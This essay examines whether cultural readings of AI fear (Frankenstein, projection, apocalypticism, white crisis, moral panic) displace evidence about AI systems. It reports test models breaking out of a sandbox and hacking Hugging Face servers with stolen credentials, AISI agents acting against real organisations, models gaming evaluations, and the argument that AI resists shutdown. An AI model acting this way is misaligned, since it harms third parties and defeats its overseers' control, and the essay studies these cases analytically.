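# Fears of AI read as social anxiety: what cultural interpretations explain, and whether they displace evidence about AI systems

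## What does it mean to read a fear of AI as a sign of something else?

Computer scientists and government testers tend to study fears of artificial intelligence (AI) by examining the machines, to learn whether they could do what people fear, while historians, anthropologists, literary critics and media scholars tend to examine the people who are afraid. Many in the second group conclude that the fear expresses something besides a judgement about machines, such as guilt about capitalism, religious hopes of an end time, racial unease, or the recurring panic over new media. An interpretation that explains a fear of AI by the culture, psychology or politics of those who voice it is called a *culturalist reading* here. Such a reading can reveal a good deal about a society, but it is an open question whether it also gets in the way of finding out what AI systems do.

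### Three questions about one headline

In July 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, disclosed that AI models it was testing for hacking skill had broken into another company's servers. Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026) covered the disclosure for the Associated Press in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, adding in the second half of the headline that some people saw it as a "warning shot". A reader can ask three different questions about that headline.

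One question is what the journalists wrote and how they put it. This is a question about *discourse*, which means what people say, write and show about a subject, studied in its own right. "Rogue" and "broke free" are words for a mutineer or an escaped prisoner. The reporters open by likening the episode to science fiction, and later write that the technology "apparently decided on its own" to pick its target. Other writers handled the same event differently. Kervin (2026), in *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem*, turned it into a story about obedience. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) complains that "rogue" treats software as a person, which makes for good clickbait and hides the important issues. It also counts three major incidents of AI agents getting out of their test environments. To answer a question about discourse, a scholar needs the texts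 and pictures themselves, preferably many of them from different outlets and years, but doesn't need access to the model.

Why people believe the headline or pass it on is a separate question. One possible explanation comes from John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University quoted by the Associated Press, who observed that the disclosure suits a company preparing to sell shares because investors hear "dangerous" and think "powerful". Other possible explanations are that researchers who had called for a slowdown for years had reason to welcome an event that supported their case, and that readers who grew up with *The Terminator* already had a picture of dangerous AI in mind. Researchers can test such explanations with surveys, interviews, experiments that show different groups different wordings of the same news, and records of who paid to spread a story.

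A *claim about the system* is a statement about what an AI system does or would do, and tests, incidents or technical arguments can support or weaken it. According to OpenAI, the models began in a "highly isolated" test environment, found a way onto the internet, and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in search of information they needed for their task. To check this, an investigator would want both companies' logs, the exact instructions the models received, a list of the safeguards OpenAI had switched off, and repeat runs with different settings. The settings matter because OpenAI had asked the models for "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths" and had loosened their guardrails. Some critics therefore found the outcome unsurprising.

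Answering one of these questions mostly leaves the others open. Even if Thickstun is entirely right about investors, the models still used stolen credentials. He also told the reporters that the skills that let a model attack a network let it analyse threats and build defences too. Trials of defensive tools could support or refute that claim, while his remark about investors needs evidence about how companies raise money. Both are sceptical remarks by one expert in one news story, and it is easy to treat the remark about investors as if it were about what the models can do.

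The separation is not perfect. When a company is the main source of information about its own incident, its interest in a frightening story gives outsiders a reason to trust its account less and to ask for the logs, though that interest doesn't show what the logs contain.

### A modest reading and a strong one

Cultural interpretations of AI fears vary in how much they claim. In the modest form, culture shapes which fears are most prominent and how people picture them. One example is *AI narratives*, a project that the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, ran with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. It holds that centuries of stories about humans and machines have taught the public to imagine AI as a superhuman intelligence with a body, and that these stories influence what societies find worrying or exciting. These claims could be true whether AI is harmless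 or deadly.

The modest reading could explain a lot. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) argues against the fear of extinction, and the technology site VentureBeat ran it under a picture of a robot staring at knives. The warnings Franzen was answering concerned software, including a suggestion that AI could take over the internet. Engineering doesn't explain why the picture shows a robot and knives, but a history of films and magazine covers might.

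The strong form of a culturalist reading holds that a fear of AI is *really* about something else, so there is no need to examine the machine. Only the claim about what the fear expresses rests on cultural evidence. The conclusion that the machine needs no examination depends on assuming that a fear with such a source could not also be a response to a real danger. Workers who fear a factory's boiler partly because they hate the owner may still be right that the boiler is unsafe. *Displacement* occurs when someone interprets a fear instead of assessing whether it is justified.

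Writers can slide from the modest form to the strong one without saying so. Choi and Babcock's *American Paranoia*, an essay on how American news outlets write about AI, argues that stories of fear reveal at least as much about the narrator as about the thing feared. They say they will not try to explain how AI works. Yet by the end they urge readers to stop accepting that the all-powerful, amoral AI of anxious journalism "is real in exactly the ways that anxious discourses claim". That is a claim about AI itself, and a reading of newspaper articles cannot support it. They do qualify it, since "exactly" allows that the fears could be partly right. They also grant that paranoid people can perceive true things, and they list harms that AI has already done. The essay therefore sits somewhere between the two forms, and a reader has to check each sentence to see whether its conclusion is about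 the people or the machine.

### What safety researchers mean by their terms

Engineers do not write a modern AI model's behaviour line by line. They train the model on examples and feedback, and it may not behave as they wanted. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers or users did not intend. The term implies neither malice nor consciousness, so it covers both the mutiny in the Associated Press headline and the over-literal obedience in Kervin's. A model that hacks a company because hacking was a route to its goal and nobody had ruled it out has done something its developers did not intend. Describing the model as obedient rather than rebellious is more accurate, but it does not solve the safety problem. People can still argue over how much of the July episode was misalignment and how much was careless test design. To settle that, they would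 need to know what OpenAI's staff intended, which neither metaphor reveals.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that an AI system could pose one without matching human intelligence in every area. They wrote that the systems in use at the time posed none, because their abilities and uses were too limited. They added that safety techniques that work on existing systems might fail on stronger ones and so create false confidence. Claims about existential risk therefore concern mainly future systems, and records of past events cannot settle them alone. An argument for such a risk has to connect observed misalignment to the growth of capabilities and to whether methods of control will keep up, and critics can dispute any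 of these steps.

Estimates of the danger are personal judgements about that whole chain. Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. The two men disagree about what will happen, and neither is offering a culturalist reading.

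Most of the *behavioural evidence* in these disputes, the records of what AI systems did, comes from two kinds of document. One kind reports an *evaluation*, a test in which a developer or an outside body sets a model tasks under known conditions and records the results. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the most advanced systems since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of findings. Evaluations can mislead in both directions. Testers often remove safeguards to see the most a model can do, so an alarming result may overstate the danger in ordinary use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a reassuring result may understate the danger.

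An *incident report* describes, after the event, something a system did outside the limits its operators intended. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers AI agents that acted against real people and organisations during one of the institute's own hacking tests. It gives the dates, how many runs there were and how many went wrong, the testers' choices that contributed, and what the investigators could not resolve, including how far the agents took the situation to be fictional. AISI called the behaviour "unsanctioned". *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026), written for civil servants, covers the same events under a line saying that the models "went rogue". Readers can study the drama in the press coverage by comparing it with AISI's fairly sober original.

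### From *R.U.R.* to the extinction statement

The fear of intelligent machines is older than the technology. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*), which introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour, artificial workers rise up and kill every human being but one. Čapek had no such machines to describe, and critics have long read the play as a response to mass industry and the mechanised killing of the First World War. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal could draw on a century of later stories when they surveyed the hopes and fears in fiction about intelligent machines.

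Isaac Asimov, the American science-fiction writer, thought people had come to expect by reflex that an artificial being would turn on its maker. He called this the *Frankenstein complex*, after Mary Shelley's 1818 novel. The phrase appears in his 1947 story "Little Lost Robot", in which managers have weakened one of the robots' built-in safety rules in a few machines. When the robot psychologist Susan Calvin objects, a colleague attributes her objection to a Frankenstein complex, while granting that the complex has some justification. Calvin is right, and an altered robot eventually attacks her. The story is fiction and proves nothing about real machines, but it illustrates the strong reading, because the colleague answers a warning about one particular robot with a diagnosis of the person who gave it.

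The fear entered mainstream politics in 2023. On 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, also a non-profit, issued a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contains no argument, so its weight comes from its signatories. They knew the systems well, which supported reading it as expert testimony, and several of them sold the systems, which supported reading it as advertising.

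That November, governments met at Bletchley Park in England and commissioned the international report that Bengio now chairs. The Frankenstein image also remained in use. In the Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026), US Vice President JD Vance scolds AI companies for demanding global governance while they keep building. Two days earlier, Hale (2026) had used the same monster in the headline of *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'*, a story about American lawmakers who want guardrails before the midterm elections. Using the image evidently commits nobody to a policy, and readers can learn even less from it about the machines.

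Some political statements about AI now include claims that can be checked against evidence. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AISI believes, though it is not certain, that AI's capabilities could exceed people's ability to oversee them. The institute also sees "significant limitations" in present safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on stronger systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A scholar of discourse might well analyse the metaphor of a "tipping point", but finding out whether a given safety method works on a stronger model requires testing.

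### Why study the fear, and why some researchers object

A fear can influence spending, laws and careers whether or not it is justified, which is reason enough to study it. A historian can explain why crowds rioted during the cholera epidemics of the 1830s without disputing that cholera kills. The Royal Society adds a practical reason, which is that public dialogue about AI needs a sound basis, and the ideas people already have about AI affect which benefits and dangers they notice.

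Choi and Babcock point out that Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and other Black women and women of colour were documenting how digital technologies harmed marginalised groups long before ChatGPT made elites anxious. If fear of a superhuman machine drew attention that those findings did not, the reason may lie in the culture of newsrooms and parliaments, which computer science is not equipped to study. Choi and Babcock also want readers to remember that companies build these systems and people profit from them. Talk of a machine with a will of its own can obscure those people's responsibility.

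The safety researchers Critch and Krueger complained that existential risk from AI first became popular as a science-fiction trope, that the press favored the sensational version, and that this put some academics off the subject. They wanted to move past such shallow treatments to more analytical methods. To someone who shares that view, a cultural interpretation can seem like another way of keeping the conversation on films. A critic who interpreted the fear of AI as a Frankenstein story in 2020 could interpret it the same way after the break-in at Hugging Face. Because no event can change this interpretation, it doesn't help someone decide whether to release a model.

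Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly. Governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof. Studying why people are frightened does not produce that evidence any sooner, but it may help a government see why it is attending to one danger and ignoring another.

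In making this complaint, Critch and Krueger also use culture to explain belief. To explain why their colleagues had written so little about existential risk, they cite the stigma of science fiction and a tradition in computer science of not discussing the harm a new technology might do. On their account, calm about AI has social causes too, so a scholar who studies the sources of alarm could study the sources of calm in the same way.

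## Which anxieties do scholars find in stories about AI?

Scholars who interpret stories about AI have paid more attention to the causes of alarm than to the causes of calm. Several think that hopes for AI and fears of it have the same source, but they disagree about what it is. Depending on the scholar, people who tell stories about murderous machines are worried about disobedient servants, becoming cold and mechanical themselves, death, or the decline of white power. The scholars also make assumptions about real machines, often in a single sentence, and several of those sentences were written before ChatGPT was released.

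### Servants that could refuse

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | What people want from AI | Matching fear | What people dread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Much longer lives | Inhumanity | Losing their identity |
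| Ease | A life free of work | Obsolescence | Becoming redundant |
| Gratification | Having their desires fulfilled | Alienation | Becoming redundant to each other |
| Dominance | Power over others | Uprising | AI turning against them |

In their account, each hope becomes a fear when people lose control of the machine. A machine that does all the work gives people leisure as long as they control it, but makes them unnecessary if nobody controls it or only their former employer does. In a lecture for the University of Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education, Dihal explained that to imagine machines that could fulfil their hopes, people have to give them humanlike qualities, and a machine with those qualities could choose to do something else.

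Computer scientists have made an argument similar to Dihal's about real machines. *From Apocalyptic Threat to Object of Mockery* (Trifunović, Mandić and Baković, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell and two colleagues, who argued in 2015 that a system that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to stop people from switching it off or reassigning it, since either would keep it from finishing. In both arguments, the abilities that make the machine useful also make it hard to control. A survey of novels and films can support Dihal's argument, which is about imagined machines, but only work on AI systems can support Russell's.

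The long history of such stories doesn't count against the engineering argument. Storytellers may have spotted a real difficulty early, or engineers may have picked the idea up from stories, and the survey can't show which happened. Cave and Dihal write that perceptions of AI "may be quite detached from the reality of the technology", which leaves open that some are not.

A survey of this kind is likely to miss some fears because they make poor stories. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) lists several, including fragile digital infrastructure, biased decisions and the loss of privacy, and warns that humanoid robots could overshadow them. The report came out of four workshops with more than 150 participants, including AI researchers, film scholars, journalists and politicians. One speaker had analysed a dataset of over 100,000 film subtitles and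 found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI. Members of the public also raised control when they discussed machine learning with scientists. So the theme does not depend only on which 300 works Cave and Dihal chose.

It is harder to infer how gloomy a society is from the number of gloomy stories it produces. Participants in the workshops offered more mundane explanations for the many killer robots in fiction and the news. Stories need conflict, and a perfect world bores people. Studios pay for films that resemble earlier successes, and newspapers under time pressure use pictures of the Terminator. If those explanations are right, even a cheerful society with a film industry would produce many stories about robot uprisings, and scholars who want to know how anxious people are would have to ask them.

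Much of the Royal Society report's advice also depends on a judgement about technology. The report warns of "false fears" that could misdirect debate or lead governments to regulate things that need no regulation. It calls these fears false partly because many stories about AI concern matters it considers "decades if not centuries away", and it adds that humanlike AI may never be possible. The report doesn't argue for these claims, which was reasonable enough in a 2018 document about storytelling.

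The assumption has since held up in part. An army of metal soldiers still looks like the wrong thing to worry about, but after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, software that acts outside its operators' limits is no longer a distant prospect. Anyone who uses the report today to sort false fears from true ones would have to reassess that second fear. The report's remarks on stereotypes, such as that stock pictures of robots tend to show a white plastic man with Caucasian features, can stand because they didn't depend on a forecast.

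### Seeing ourselves in the robot

Michael Szollosy, a cultural scholar at the University of Sheffield, looks for a deeper source of the anxiety. In *Freud, Frankenstein and our fear of robots* (2016), he asks why popular media keep turning robots into monsters, whatever their makers intend them for. His material ranges from *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.* to *Blade Runner*, *The Terminator* and the Borg of *Star Trek*, and includes newspaper headlines, one of them about a robot vacuum cleaner that "attacked" a South Korean woman's hair.

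Szollosy explains the fear of robots as *projection*, the psychoanalytic term for attributing to something else a trait or wish that one does not admit in oneself. In his account, people split off a part of themselves that they dislike, such as violence or hatred, and place it in somebody or something else, which he calls a container. They then see the container as the source of the violence and feel persecuted by it. Scapegoating works this way when an aggressive group insists that its neighbours are the violent ones. The movie robot is efficient, logical and empty, and he argues that two centuries of science and industry have left people afraid that they are turning into something similar, that "we are becoming the robots that we so fear." They therefore project the emptiness onto a machine and run away from it.

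He openly leaves real machines aside, writing that people are probably not afraid of the robots in university laboratories and that the monsters are evidence of what people fear, not of what robots are like. Szollosy (2015), in *Why Are We Afraid of Robots?*, had already said that the popular image tells us little about the future of robotics. A change in the technology cannot refute this modest reading.

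Szollosy does, however, imply a view of real machines. He complains that the press reports each "genuinely positive advance" in robotics with dire warnings in the headlines, and he hopes that designers will use his analysis to build robots the public accepts. In both remarks he assumes that the robots deserve acceptance. Yet one headline he cites reports an expert's warning about robots that can decide when and whom to kill. The newspaper added the phrase "Terminator-style", but the warning concerns a weapon that somebody might build, so it hardly belongs in the same category as the vacuum cleaner.

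In a later handbook chapter, *Living machines in our cultural imagination*, Szollosy calls public perceptions of robots and AI "hopelessly misinformed", but adds that the anxieties "cannot be dismissed merely as inaccuracies in need of correction". People who are mistaken about robots can still be expressing accurately how industrial life feels.

Szollosy more or less says that the same method could have found a different anxiety in the same films. He lists other fears that a mindless, relentless robot might represent: death, being absorbed into a collective, a mother who cannot respond emotionally, a father's authority, and a son who comes back to destroy his parents. He writes that each can be applied to the popular robot, and that which one a scholar prefers will depend on the scholar's theoretical leanings.

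Szollosy's discussion of a scene from *Blade Runner* shows how loosely a story can fit the anxiety a scholar finds in it. A character recalls a spider outside a childhood window whose hundred young hatched and ate their mother. Szollosy first interprets this as the old fantasy of being devoured by one's children, and grants that the interpretation has some validity. He then moves on to the fear of becoming mechanical, though nothing about the spider requires this. He supports the second interpretation with history, placing robot stories in an age of factories, industrialised war and theories of alienation. But the history of the 1920s would support other conclusions too. The first audiences of *R.U.R.*, watching workers revolt, might well have thought of revolution before they thought of their own excessive rationality.

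Szollosy also argues from the robots' shape. A superintelligence that wanted to wipe out humanity would have little use for two-legged soldiers with guns, so, he reasons, film-makers must give robots human form because the robots are us. The Royal Society workshops produced plainer explanations: people treat human beings as the model of intelligence, they imagine machines doing human jobs, and films need actors. Japanese fiction usually gives AI a body as well, but the machine is more often a friend or a tool. The press release for the Royal Society's report *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) sets the Terminator beside Doraemon, a pudgy robot cat. A body evidently does not have to signal dread, but the contrast fits Szollosy's broader point that the Western robot monster has a particular history.

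It is also hard to think of a robot that would contradict Szollosy's interpretation. He can read a coldly logical robot as representing the fear of reason and a savage one as representing buried animal impulses, and he says that robots frighten people so much because they contain both.

Others interpret the uprising story differently. *Between Fear and Desire, the Monster Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) similarly argues that fear of the monster is really fear of the self, but it connects that fear to mortality and the direction of civilisation. Participants in the Royal Society project suggested that the fear of an AI overlord might reflect the history of groups that ruled others by claiming superior intellect. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang interprets the story as an expression of fears about capitalism. These interpretations can be compatible, because a popular story can mean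 different things to different audiences.

Researchers would have to study people, not just films, to find out who has which anxiety. They could check, for example, whether people whose jobs make them feel like machines are more afraid of robots than others are. Until then, it is a reasonable conjecture that some viewers project other anxieties onto machines. But because interpreters start by treating the machine as a stand-in, they are unlikely to discover that some people fear machines themselves.

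### The end of the world, with and without God

In April 2018, scholars met in Bedford, England, to discuss AI and the apocalypse. Their hosts put up a marquee on a lawn that an earlier religious community, the Panacea Society, had believed was the site of the Garden of Eden. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, describe the meeting and summarise the idea that several of the speakers were responding to.

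Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, gave the name "Apocalyptic AI" to a set of beliefs in popular science books, chiefly those of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Both predicted that computer hardware would improve exponentially until machines matched human intelligence and soon far exceeded it, and that people would keep up only by merging with machines. Geraci compared these books with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra and Revelation and found the same four-part structure. The AI writers divide the world in two, with mind and machine on the good side and body and biology on the bad. They feel alienated because brains learn slowly and bodies die. They expect a glorious new world made of computation, and they expect people to enter it in transformed bodies by uploading their minds. Geraci also found a counterpart to the thousand-year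 reign of Jesus before the final destruction in the belief that technology will create a paradise on Earth before machine life replaces biological life.

The anxiety here is mostly about death, and the books that express it are hopeful. Geraci's comparison also depends less on technical assumptions than the others do. It could be correct whether or not Kurzweil's forecasts come true, because a prediction can follow a biblical pattern and still be accurate. Geraci and Robinson write that humanity's fate will be "up for grabs" *if* machines come to think a thousand times faster than people.

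The comparison does not automatically extend from Moravec and Kurzweil to everyone who worries about AI. The one-sentence extinction statement of 2023, for example, does not divide mind from body, complain about mortality, promise a paradise or mention uploading. Its only apocalyptic element is a possible end, which it shares with the warnings about nuclear war and pandemics that it uses for comparison. Some of the signatories may well hold beliefs like Kurzweil's, but a scholar would have to show that from their other writing.

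The anthropologist Beth Singler argued that anxiety lies behind hope about AI as well as despair. In her approach, which she called an "anthropology of anxiety", she records incidents in which people express fear, describes the forms the fear takes, and traces what culture contributed to them. She observed these people directly, unlike scholars who work only from books and films.

One of Singler's two cases was a two-day conference at a British university, run by a philosophical society whose members wanted to derive a single rule for all ethical decisions. About 50 to 60 people came, mostly young white men, with about four men to every woman. A speaker she calls E told them that technology could phase out suffering in all sentient creatures, and that they should do more about it than write journal articles. Singler heard in this an old religious promise of new bodies and a world without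 pain. She also heard distress about the present, since people who are content with human nature don't campaign to redesign it. When she remarked that the group's search for the ultimate good sounded like a search for God, the members strongly denied it.

Singler's other case was LessWrong, an online forum devoted to improving human reasoning, whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also works on AI safety. In 2010 a member called Roko proposed that a future superintelligence, built to do as much good as possible, might punish everyone who knew it was possible but did not help create it. It might even torment simulated copies of the dead. Yudkowsky banned the topic and wrote that the post had caused some readers psychological damage. Singler treats this episode, known as Roko's Basilisk, as a case of existential despair and notes that members compared the idea with Pascal's wager and with the hell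 they had heard about in Sunday school.

Singler shows convincingly that the Basilisk, a thought experiment with a religious structure, frightened some people who mostly called themselves non-religious. But the Basilisk is unusual even for LessWrong. The usual argument that AI could cause a catastrophe depends only on a capable system whose aims differ from those its makers intended, not on a vengeful machine or a simulated afterlife. Singler mentions the forum's work on that problem but analyses the Basilisk.

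To explain the despair, Singler adapts an idea from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who described dirt as "matter out of place". Soil from a flower bed, for example, becomes disgusting on a dinner plate. Singler proposes that AI makes people anxious because it is "mind out of place", a mind perceived where they do not expect one. Writing in 2019, she adds that artificial minds do not yet exist.

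Most of her explanation survives without that last assumption, which is a point in its favour. The soil on Douglas's plate is real, and a machine could likewise upset people's categories whether or not it had anything like a mind. Without the assumption, the explanation no longer suggests that frightened people are perceiving something that isn't there. Philosophers still dispute whether any AI system has a mind, but the danger doesn't depend on the answer. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, was the same problem for the owners of the servers whether or not a mind was involved.

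Singler's idea also suggests a testable prediction. If the anxiety comes from a confusion of categories, it should fade as people get used to talking to chatbots, but if it comes from what the systems can do, it should grow as reports of their abilities accumulate.

### When the fear is treated as rhetoric

In Bedford, Syed Mustafa Ali of the Open University argued that Geraci's "we" implicitly meant white Westerners. Geraci and Robinson published the critique and called it a "powerful remonstrance" for showing that Geraci's account had left out race and colonialism.

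Ali's central term, "white crisis", refers to a period when white dominance meets growing resistance and people who count as white feel under threat. He connects such periods with talk of the end of the world, beginning with the Crusades and Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk who cast the Muslim ruler Saladin as a figure of the Antichrist. He then traces the connection through Columbus, who shared some of Joachim's ideas, to present-day futurists. In his interpretation, the world whose end people dread is the order that Europeans built after 1492. Ali therefore suggests that talk of existential risk from AI may be a strategy, possibly only a rhetorical one, for preserving white power. As present-day evidence, he points out that the futurist movement is mostly white, male and Western. He also cites a 2017 magazine feature on the people protecting the Earth from catastrophe, whose photograph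 showed six white Europeans.

Ali says white crisis contributes to these ideas but is not their sole cause. He goes further than the other scholars here about the machines themselves, arguing that the plausibility of an AI apocalypse should be assessed politically, not scientifically. On that view, no experiment could bear on the question. Yet he also makes a technical forecast, that technologies that enhance human intelligence may be the more serious threat, and judging it requires some knowledge of what those technologies can do.

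The demographic evidence also lacks a comparison group, which weakens it. People who dismiss existential risk work at many of the same universities and companies as people who fear it. If the sceptics are just as likely to be white and male, race and sex cannot explain why one group is afraid and the other is not. A resemblance between a crusading monk and a software engineer nine centuries later does not establish the engineer's motives.

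Ali's argument is stronger when he asks who counts as "humanity" in warnings about AI. Many peoples have already lived through the end of their world, usually at European hands, and researchers who treat such an end as an unprecedented future event overlook them. That criticism would hold even if every technical argument for existential risk were sound. Ali has since extended his criticism from talk about AI to AI itself. In *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology* (2024), he describes AI as an expression of a racialised political theology and argues that people should oppose it.

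Szollosy and Ali both look for what lies behind fears of AI, but they interpret those fears very differently. Szollosy thinks people's fears reveal something true about their lives, and he wants engineers to listen to them. Ali treats the fear of extinction mainly as a tactic in a struggle over power. Szollosy's account gives engineers a reason to talk to the public and Ali's gives them a reason to distrust the people issuing the warnings, but neither shows whether a particular system is safe.

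Choi and Babcock also find racial anxiety in fears of AI. They write that worries about human extinction strongly resemble the worries about "white replacement" that some groups on the American right express, though they give the comparison only part of a sentence. Their main model is *The Paranoid Style in American Politics*, the historian Richard Hofstadter's 1964 essay on people who see vast conspiracies threatening the nation. Hofstadter had in mind the American right of the McCarthy era, but Choi and Babcock find the same style in articles about AI from both Fox News and *The New York Times*.

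They pasted a selection of articles into ChatGPT and asked it what each author feared, then asked which keywords and emotions the answers shared. One summary included the word "erosion", as in the erosion of privacy. They had not noticed the word before, but when they went back to the articles, they found the theme there. They built part of their argument on it because erosion is a natural process, so the word makes the damage sound inevitable.

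They say that they do not regard the chatbot as an unproblematic tool, and they did return to the texts. But they asked what the author feared, so the answers were fears. Asking what the author hoped for, or what evidence the author gave, would have produced a different list from the same articles. They do not say how many articles they used or how often the journalists themselves wrote "erosion". They also made no comparison with articles on other subjects, so a reader cannot tell whether the tone is peculiar to AI. Their keywords include "facial recognition", "discrimination" and "surveillance", which name practices that a reporter can investigate now, but the label "paranoid" covers these and "existential threat" equally.

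Choi and Babcock set the workings of AI aside, but their historical argument assumes that AI is not different in kind from other new technologies. They compare it with Photoshop, the camera, video games, the internet and writing, and describe a repeated moral panic. The comparison with Photoshop holds as long as AI does only what a person at a keyboard tells it to do, but it is less useful for systems that choose their own steps towards a goal. Choi and Babcock would answer that human beings are always involved. They were in July 2026, when OpenAI's staff had loosened the guardrails, but that helps establish who is responsible more than it explains how the software behaved.

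### Laughing at the machine

The ethnographers Vesna Trifunović, Marina Mandić and Krinka Baković, of the Serbian Academy of Sciences and Arts, tried to explain how the same technology could be terrifying and ridiculous at once. To study the terror, they searched for articles with terms such as "existential risk", "singularity" and "AI doomers", and stopped early because the plot was always the same. They also gathered more than a hundred jokes from social media and from lists of AI's funniest failures, and kept about fifty after removing repeats. In one, ChatGPT mistook a picture of the cartoon ogre Shrek for the *Mona Lisa*. In another, Google's chatbot recommended petrol to spice up spaghetti sauce.

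Trifunović and colleagues borrow their explanation from the philosopher Noël Carroll, who studied why horror turns so easily into comedy. For Carroll, a monster has to be both dangerous and "impure", meaning that it mixes categories people normally keep apart. A zombie is both dead and alive, and an intelligent machine is a lifeless object that seems to have a mind. People find this mixture funny when it is harmless and frightening when it is dangerous. Carroll's impurity is close to Singler's mind out of place, but making danger a separate condition is an improvement, because whether a machine really is dangerous is a factual question that his theory cannot answer.

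The ethnographers point out that artificial general intelligence, a system that could match or outdo people at most mental tasks, does not exist, and that many researchers doubt today's methods will lead to it. They conclude that jokes express more realistic risks than the apocalyptic articles do. The jokes have considerable merit because they come from people who have used the tools, spread fast, and teach people to check what a chatbot says. Some concern real harm, such as the American lawyer who cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, or the New York chatbot that told business owners they could keep part of their workers' tips.

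But a collection of blunders is a poor guide to what a system can do at its best, since nobody compiles lists of correct answers. A system can also be dangerous without being sensible, and one that mistakes Shrek for the *Mona Lisa* might still break into a server. Trifunović and colleagues come close to admitting this when they discuss the term "existential risk", which they want to extend to grave threats against individuals and communities. Their first example is the ability of new models to give laypeople detailed technical instructions that bioterrorists could use. That danger comes from a model's competence, so jokes about blunders like petrol in the spaghetti sauce would not warn anyone of it.

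They also suggest that the experts who predict catastrophe may be influenced by the same cultural categories as everyone else. Some may be, but that is no reason to think Russell's reasoning about systems that resist being switched off is mistaken. Earlier in the article, they set out that reasoning and call the loss of control a legitimate subject for research.

The ethnographers' material dates from 2024 and 2025, and jokes about AI go out of date quickly. A picture of a six-fingered hand is evidence about the image generator that made it, and the next version may draw five fingers. If AI systems blunder less often as their abilities grow, Carroll's theory predicts that people will go from laughing at them to fearing them again. The ethnographers' explanation of why people laugh would be no weaker, but their ranking of the risks would need new evidence about AI systems.

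## Is fear of AI a moral panic or a sales pitch?

Choi and Babcock described fear of new technology as a recurring moral panic, and several writers said much the same about AI in the autumn of 2026. In sociology, a *moral panic* is public alarm, out of proportion to the harm, about a group or thing portrayed as a threat to society's values. Calling fear of AI a moral panic is therefore a claim about the size of the danger as well as about the public's behaviour. Other writers explain the alarm by saying that AI companies encourage it because it helps them sell their products.

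### Cohen's stages and a later checklist

The sociologist Stanley Cohen developed the idea in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted to seaside skirmishes in the early 1960s between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, divides Cohen's description into six stages:

1. People begin to see a condition, event, person or group as a threat to society's values and interests.
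2. The mass media present it in a stylised and stereotyped way.
3. Editors, bishops, politicians and other respectable people take a stand against it.
4. Recognised experts announce their diagnoses and solutions.
5. The authorities work out ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones.
6. The problem disappears, drops out of sight, or gets worse and becomes more visible.

Cohen did not think the sequence was inevitable. In his account, journalists exaggerated what had happened, predicted worse, and turned "Mod" and "Rocker" into words for trouble, all through ordinary newsgathering rather than conspiracy. Campaigners took up the cause. Police, courts and politicians, now looking for trouble, found more of it, and Parliament passed a new law on criminal damage. The young people became *folk devils*, figures who stand for whatever is going wrong with society. Cohen thought adults were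 reacting as much to what the youths stood for as to what they did.

The AI alarm of September 2026 went through most of these stages within about two weeks. The science writer Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* traces it to Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Hubinger backed him, estimating a more than 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade, and the media took up the story. Senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC's *Newsnight* that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen to such experts, according to Ball's earlier column, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton told the same programme that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". President Trump then proposed an "AI Force" and an "AI Czar" but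 said the existing justice system could deal with anything bad, according to Michael Lind's *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (2026). Trump's reliance on the existing justice system is a clear example of what Cohen described as authorities falling back on old methods.

But the reaction to a real epidemic also goes through Cohen's stages. Doctors report a new disease, newspapers dramatise it, politicians take a stand, experts propose remedies and the authorities act. Cohen's sequence describes how alarm can spread, whether or not the alarm is justified.

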